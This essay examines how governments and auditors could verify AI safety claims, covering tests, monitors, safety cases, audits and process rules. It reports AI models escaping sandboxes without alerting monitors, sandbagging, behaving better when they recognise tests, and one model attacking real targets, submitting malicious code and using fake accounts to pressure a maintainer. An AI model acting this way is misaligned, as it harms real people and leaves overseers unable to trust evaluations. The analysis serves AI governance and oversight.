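| Rule | Evidence of compliance | Who could check | Doubt that remains |
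|---|---|---|---|
| The developer filed a safety report | The report | Anyone, if it is public | Whether the report is true and complete |
| The developer ran a named test on a named model | Test records, or the same result from a second run | An evaluator with access to the model | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Security measures are in place | Inspections, access records and staged break-ins | Security specialists on site | Whether a better attacker would get in |
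| The developer used a safety method in training | Code, data and saved copies of the unfinished model | An auditor who can repeat parts of the training | Whether the method worked |
| A regulator accepted a safety case | The written argument and the decision | Anyone can confirm the decision, but few people can judge the argument | Whether the argument is wrong or left something out |
| The system is in fact safe | Nobody knows what would be enough | Nobody at present | How the system will behave in situations nobody has tested |

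A developer could comply with the first five rules and still release a system that does serious harm. Baker and colleagues warn that a verified rule may still fail to achieve its purpose. This applies to all five rules, and each leaves a different gap.

### Reports and tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report on new models. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance worldwide. Officials can easily confirm that a company has filed a report. Filing helps even if nobody checks the contents, because courts, journalists and employees can use a false public statement against the company. A foreign government would gain less, since it would have to rely on American courts to punish the lie.

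Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much new frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicate an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it, and show with further tests that it has done so, before releasing the model widely. Inspectors who had confirmed which model a data centre was running could repeat the test and compare the results.

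The rule would have to define "the model" carefully. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. A test of Fable would therefore reveal little about what a thief could do with Mythos.

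Outside evaluators also need the company's cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the first time Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its pre-release testing. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. A treaty could make access depend less on goodwill by treating a refusal as a violation in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention.

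### Security measures and training methods

Security specialists can inspect an AI company's locks, check who has copied a model's files, and try to break in. If they can't break in, the company knows its defences stopped those specialists, but a hostile intelligence agency might have more time and better tools.

Developers also use *monitors*, often AI models themselves, to stop an AI agent before it does harm. An inspector can confirm that a monitor is switched on, but that doesn't show how much it catches. AISI studied this by telling models to try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*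 (2026). It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

AISI had tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But the trend is a problem for any rule that only requires companies to have a monitor, because they could all keep complying while their monitors caught less and less.

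An auditor who repeated parts of a training run could confirm that the developer had used a safety method, but not that the method had worked. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave, which includes acting the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had used the constitution in training, but would need other evidence to learn whether Claude behaves that way.

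### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required offshore oil operators to submit safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

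Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind about the company's own models. Part of it concerns *misalignment*, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage in many of the remaining cases, and that it has considered the relevant threats well enough.

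Anthropic concludes that undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and tests of the finished models. It thinks each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether that is justified depends on how likely the four are to fail together. Suppose each had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of all four missing it would be less than 1%. If they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both its tests of current models and much of its experience with earlier ones.

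The rating can also change quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic was right to respond to the evidence, but a regulator that had accepted the earlier argument would have had to decide whether its approval still applied, and a foreign government might have reached a different answer.

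Regulators also need to know in advance what would count as too dangerous. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on problems that included research on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not specified what higher score would have crossed the threshold. The mathematicians who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had settled their standard before they saw the proof. Without a comparable standard for safety, two governments could accept the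 same test results and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous.

### Why a good test result can mislead

Testers can try only a small part of what a system will encounter. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests that resemble ordinary use, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of cases. At that rate, a model that performs 10 million tasks a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. Testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in a million tasks.

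Safety tests might not resemble how people use an AI model later. Companies connect models to new tools and let the models work alone for longer, and criminals look for requests the testers did not think of.

A model can also score below its ability on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, it may lack the skills or it may not have used them. An agreement could make this problem worse. If a treaty restricted every model that scored above a certain mark, a developer would have a reason to train its model to score just below it, just as navies designed cruisers to fit the treaty limits.

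*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a separate problem because it can make a model look safer in tests than it is in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a probable test and in 30% when it does not. If it recognises one in 96% of the evaluators' runs, they will record misbehaviour in about 2%. In ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test, the rate could be close to 30%.

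A model may also behave badly because it treats everything around it as simulated. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

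Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

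The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe it was in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that is often wrong about what is real could make the same mistake outside a test. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to a bad result than to a good one, since a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

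### The results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour. In one test, it deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, did so in 3.3%. These figures are compatible with the 45% success rate in AISI's escape test because AISI told the models to escape and measured how often they succeeded, while Anthropic measured how often they crossed the boundary without being told to.

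However, Mythos 5.2 is also more alert to tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. Still, better training and better recognition of tests could both have contributed to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed in October about which of the two explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

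Evaluators could try to separate the explanations by comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not. If the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, only four runs in 100 would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all four, the evaluators could not rule out that it would misbehave about half the time when it did not suspect a test.

Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness that the model does not put into words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice.

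| Model | Share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that these percentages do not show in which direction awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Another government would need exactly that information to decide how far to rely on the 3.1%. If suspicion of a test made the model slightly more cautious, the figure would be roughly right. If it accounted for most of the improvement, the figure would be of little use outside the laboratory.

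Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out what it suspects, but that reasoning may become less informative. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can do more work without writing it down can also leave more out of its written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits and monitoring were likely to change as AI improved. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. It also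 states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

### How imperfect tests can still stop a release

Companies sometimes hold back a model even when doing so hurts their business. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns. To be useful in a decision like this, a test only has to reveal a problem serious enough to stop a release, not prove that the model is safe.

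A treaty could ban the release of any model that failed an agreed set of tests. Governments would understand that passing did not prove a model safe, but the ban would still keep some dangerous models off the market.

But OpenAI made its decision voluntarily. A rival government would want to know whether the company would have made the same decision if a competitor had been about to overtake it. If a company later released a new version of a model it had held back, an outsider could not tell from the release alone whether the company had fixed the problem or had just trained the model to pass the safety tests. Evaluators can make that kind of training less likely to work by keeping some tests secret, but then the company has to trust that the secret tests are fair.

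### What an auditor could establish

Some of these doubts concern the company more than the model, and an independent auditor could reduce them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims. They would examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. They would have access to staff, training processes, the model's inner workings, and records of how the company uses its chips.

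The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
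| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company had disclosed all its important models, that its training records were genuine, and that the tested model was the one in use. Data-centre inspectors face the same tasks, so the highest level probably depends on the monitoring equipment that engineers have yet to build and test. That equipment would not improve the tests themselves. An auditor could be certain that a company had reported its results honestly and still not know how the model would behave when it did not detect a test.

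Brundage and colleagues warn that companies adjust their models and the software around them so often that an audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A treaty body would therefore need continuous monitoring, with new reviews after each major release or serious incident.

A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals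 at Enron and other American companies.

These safeguards could give American customers and insurers good reason to trust an audit of an American company, but China would need more. Even an AAL-4 audit is designed to catch a company that deceives its auditor, while a rival state would also worry that the government was helping the company do it. Washington could order an American auditor to stay silent, or move the most sensitive work to a military laboratory outside the audit, and Beijing could do the same with a Chinese auditor. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who would have this problem however competent they were.

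Rivals could rely on audits more if their own experts took part, but the auditors would need to see the secrets that each government most wants to keep from the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to a few members of the audit team, at the company's site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that would reveal too much, they suggest having an AI system analyse the material and give the auditors a summary. The first suggestion could work between rivals if each side chose some of those team members. The second would require both governments to trust the AI system that wrote the summary, which is a version of the problem the audit was meant to solve.

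### Where proof is possible

People can verify some kinds of safety much more thoroughly because they can define "safe" exactly. For example, engineers can prove mathematically that an ordinary computer program has a certain security property, and a computer can check the proof.

Suppose the goal is to show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A tester could run a million inputs and miss the one that causes a crash. A proof would cover every input up to that size, but no larger ones. Such proofs can take a lot of expert work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

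Engineers can state exactly which parts of memory a program may use, because the program's rules determine this. Nobody can define "does not help people do harm" as exactly. An explanation of how a poison affects the nerves could help a doctor save a patient or help a murderer choose a weapon, depending on what the reader intends and does next. Mathematicians can prove narrower properties of some AI models, such as that a small change to an image will not change how the model labels it, but an agreement on dangerous AI would need to cover far more.

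Proofs could still help with the simpler rules. Engineers might prove that a program never releases a model's files without two approvals, or that a monitoring device sends an inspector only "pass" or "fail". Each government could check the proof with its own software, as the mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis. People would still have to confirm that the proven statement matched the rule they wanted, that the device was running the program in the proof, and that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

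### Rules about process

If nobody can verify that a system is safe, governments could regulate how companies develop it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. A rule might require a company to test new models in a sealed environment, have independent staff review the results, and give a named person the power to stop the work. Two governments could agree on these steps and check that companies follow them without first agreeing on how safe a system must be.

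Process rules can also apply before a company releases anything. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so rules about products on the market would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, similar to the rules for other dangerous experiments.

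The main objection is that people can follow a process without making anything safer. Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests when Mythos 5 attacked real targets. An inspector would have found that AISI had followed its usual procedure, at least on this point. AISI has since changed the procedure, but it did so because of the incident, not because a compliance check had found a problem.

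Safety checks can become a formality over time. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

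Regulators can guard against this by measuring results as well as compliance. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* reports that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes between what regulators do, whether companies comply, and whether the original problem gets smaller. He thinks the best measures are almost always of the last of these. For AI, governments could count how often models that passed every required step later caused serious incidents. If incidents increased while compliance remained perfect, governments would know the process needed to change.

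Improving the rules after incidents works better for frequent, minor failures than for a catastrophe, which might leave no chance to improve them. It also depends on companies and rival governments reporting their incidents honestly. But an outsider can learn something from how often a review process stops a company from doing what it wants. If every company's models passed every review for years, the models might all be safe or the reviews might be too easy, and a rival government would have good reason to ask for harder ones.
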